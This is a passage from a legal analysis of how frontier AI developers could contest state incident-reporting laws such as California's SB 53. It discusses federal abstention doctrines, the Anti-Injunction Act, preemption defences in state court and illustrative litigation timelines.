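By contrast, an attorney general's penalty suit under SB 53 would have all the usual marks of a civil enforcement case that the Supreme Court has listed: the state sues to punish a wrongful act, often after an investigation and a formal complaint. A developer could reply that the frontier statutes contain no criminal penalties, whereas Ohio's action against a cinema in *Huffman v. Pursue* (1975) was closely tied to the state's criminal law. That reply would probably fail, because the Court has also applied *Younger* to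 a lawyer's disciplinary hearing and a state civil-rights complaint. A New York or Illinois hearing over daily fines could also trigger abstention, but an employee's private suit should not.

A developer cannot avoid the rule by relying on preemption. In *New Orleans Public Service v. Council of New Orleans* (1989), the Court saw no greater federal interest in protecting federal statutes than in protecting constitutional rights. It left open whether a "facially conclusive" preemption claim might be different. A developer might be able to make such a claim if Congress expressly banned state incident-reporting rules, but not under present law. The recognised exceptions, for bad faith, harassment and patently invalid statutes, are also narrow.

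*Younger* does not stop a developer from suing in federal court when the state's case is against another developer. If California sued one company over its framework, a rival with a similar framework would face no state case and would have better evidence of a credible threat. The California case also would not stop the first company from challenging the New York or Illinois statute.

### When the state files second

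Filing first in federal court does not always keep a case there, as the Supreme Court's *Hicks v. Miranda* (1975) shows. In November 1973 police in Buena Park, California, seized four copies of the film *Deep Throat*, and prosecutors charged two cinema employees. The cinema's owners sued in federal court on 29 November, asking it to strike down the state's obscenity law. They finished serving the complaint on 14 January 1974, and the next day prosecutors added them to the criminal case. In June the federal court declared the law unconstitutional.

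The Supreme Court reversed 5–4. It applied *Younger* partly because the owners' interests were already intertwined with their employees'. The majority also held that *Younger* applies if the state prosecution begins after the federal suit but "before any proceedings of substance on the merits" in the federal court.

It is unclear exactly what that phrase requires. A federal judge had already refused the owners a temporary restraining order, partly because they seemed unlikely to win, but the majority evidently did not count that. Justice Stewart, dissenting, asked whether months of exchanging evidence would count. He thought the rule kept the race to the courthouse and let the state "leave the mark later, run a shorter course". His criticism seems right. The Court later settled in *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984) that a suit has gone far enough once the judge has granted a preliminary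 injunction.

A developer can reduce the risk by continuing to comply, filing every report under protest. The attorney general then has no violation to sue over and cannot easily use *Hicks* to displace the federal case. The developer can also seek an early hearing, or ask the state to agree not to enforce the law while the judge considers an injunction, as Colorado agreed with xAI.

### Unclear state law and complex state schemes

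Federal judges sometimes wait even though no state case exists. *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Pullman Co.* (1941) concerned a state order that required conductors on sleeping cars and so kept Black porters from running the cars on their own. It was unclear whether Texas law allowed the order. The Supreme Court told the federal court to let state judges decide that first, because their answer might make it unnecessary to decide the constitutional question.

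*Pullman* abstention is most likely when a developer's objection depends on an ambiguous phrase. If it is unclear whether SB 53 requires a company to publish the detail it wants to keep private, a narrow state-court ruling on that question might end a First Amendment dispute. The precise scope of the reporting duty matters much less if the developer argues that federal law displaces the entire duty. Some federal appeals courts also consider *Pullman* a poor fit for preemption claims, which usually depend on reading a federal statute.

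A developer sent to state court under *Pullman* can expressly reserve its federal claims and return to federal court afterwards. In California, New York and Illinois, federal appeals courts can take a quicker route by asking the state's highest court to answer the state-law question.

*Burford v. Sun Oil Co.* (1943) concerned a permit to drill in a Texas oil field. The Supreme Court held that a federal court should not disrupt Texas's system for sharing out its oil, because the system was complicated and the state had concentrated judicial review in the courts of one county. The frontier statutes have no such system. Ordinary courts hear the penalty suits, and deciding preemption does not require a judge to manage a shared resource. Iowa's utilities board admitted in *Sprint* that *Burford* could not by itself justify abstention, even though *Sprint* concerned telephone charges.

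### The Anti-Injunction Act

The Anti-Injunction Act, 28 U.S.C. § 2283, bars federal courts from halting state court proceedings unless Congress has expressly authorised an injunction, or one is necessary to aid the federal court's jurisdiction or protect its judgments. The act does not bar an order against starting a state case, so it does not block an ordinary pre-enforcement suit.

Once a state case is pending, a federal court's power to enjoin it depends partly on the developer's cause of action. In *Mitchum v. Foster* (1972), the Supreme Court held that § 1983 is an express exception to the Anti-Injunction Act. The act therefore does not bar a First Amendment claim under § 1983, though *Younger* abstention still may. Both can bar a preemption claim based only on the judge-made equitable remedy.

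Courts disagree about whether the Anti-Injunction Act applies to a state case filed after the developer has asked a federal court for an injunction. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, held in *Barancik v. Investors Funding Corp.* (1973) that it does not. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected that approach in *Standard Microsystems Corp. v. Texas Instruments* (1990). The act does not bind the United States, which gives the Justice Department another advantage over a developer.

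### Two timelines for the same dispute

In both timelines, a developer has failed to report an incident to California on time and believes federal law preempts the reporting duty. In the first timeline, the developer sues before the state does.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The attorney general declines to rule out a penalty suit | The developer has evidence of a credible threat |
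| 9 February | The developer sues in the Northern District of California and asks for a preliminary injunction | No state case is pending, so *Younger* does not apply |
| 8 March | The attorney general sues for penalties in state court | Under *Hicks*, the federal judge will probably dismiss the developer's suit |
| 16 March | Earliest hearing date under the district's usual 35-day notice rule | Probably too late |

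A preliminary injunction on 1 March would have changed the outcome, because the attorney general would then have risked contempt by suing the developer. The developer should therefore have asked for a faster hearing.

In the second timeline, the state sues first. The dates after April 2027 are only illustrative.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2027 | The attorney general files and serves the penalty suit | The state case is pending |
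| 15 March 2027 | The developer asks a federal court for an injunction | The judge dismisses the suit under *Younger* |
| 7 April 2027 | The developer's response is due in state court | It pleads preemption there, since removal on that ground would fail |
| February 2028 | The state judge rejects the defence and imposes a penalty | The developer appeals to the California Court of Appeal |
| June 2029 | The Court of Appeal affirms | The developer asks the California Supreme Court to hear the case |
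| September 2029 | The California Supreme Court declines | The developer has 90 days to petition the US Supreme Court |

### Preemption as a defence in state court

The Supremacy Clause binds state judges, so a California judge who finds that a federal statute preempts the reporting duty must refuse to impose the penalty. A state cannot change this by statute. In the Texas abortion case, the Supreme Court noted that federal constitutional defences remain available however narrowly a state statute describes them.

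If the conflict is clear from the complaint, the developer can file a demurrer, California's name for a request to dismiss a case because it would fail even if all the alleged facts were true. If preemption depends on what a federal agency ordered or what a document contained, the judge will need evidence. State judges must follow the US Supreme Court on federal law, but they do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

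A developer that loses in state court is normally bound by that judgment in any later federal case. Federal courts must generally give a state judgment the effect it would have in that state, and federal trial courts cannot hear appeals from state courts. The Supreme Court has called a similar problem a "preclusion trap" and does not require plaintiffs to use state remedies before suing under § 1983. That rule helps a developer the state has not yet sued, but it does not override *Younger* once the penalty suit begins.

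A parallel state case could also end a federal one. While Sprint's federal case was before the Supreme Court, an Iowa state judge rejected the company's preemption argument. The federal case could continue because Sprint planned to appeal, but a final state judgment might have ended it.

### Review by the US Supreme Court

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1257, either side can petition the US Supreme Court to review a final judgment of the highest state court that could hear the case. If California's courts held that federal law preempted SB 53, the state's attorney general could ask the Supreme Court to restore the state law.

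The U.S. Supreme Court can review the preemption question only if the developer raised it properly in the state courts. If the developer missed a reasonable state deadline, the judgment may rest on an adequate and independent state ground, meaning a point of state law that is enough by itself to support the result. The Court would then have no power to review the question. It would also have nothing to review if the developer won because the state courts found that the incident never happened.

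Under one of its clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If a state judge dismissed a penalty suit under that clause, the US Supreme Court could review the decision under *Michigan v. Long* (1983), even if the judge described it as a reading of California law. The judge would have to decide what federal law preempts before applying the clause, so the state-law ground would not be independent of federal law.

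In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), the Court allowed exceptions to the final-judgment requirement, including for certain cases in which reversing the state court on the federal issue would end the litigation. The pending Boulder climate case may clarify how far these exceptions cover a preemption defence rejected before trial.

### Who benefits from an injunction

If a developer overcomes all these obstacles and wins, its rivals may still gain little, because *Trump v. CASA* limited the injunctions federal courts can issue. Several trial judges had issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. Six of the nine justices concluded that such injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789. A judge may still give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if that incidentally helps others.

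*CASA* concerned federal officials, but its reasoning about the powers of equity courts applies equally to suits against state officials. An injunction against SB 53's reporting duty might need to cover the winning developer's subsidiaries, since penalties against them could defeat the injunction's purpose. Covering an unrelated company would be hard to justify.

The Court left class actions available, but a class must normally be too large for its members to sue together conveniently. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so they could more easily file one joint complaint.

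A company outside the case could still cite the ruling. If the Ninth Circuit had upheld the injunction, federal trial judges in California would have to follow its reading of the federal statute. But the attorney general could sue that company in a California court first, and the state judge would be free to disagree with the Ninth Circuit.
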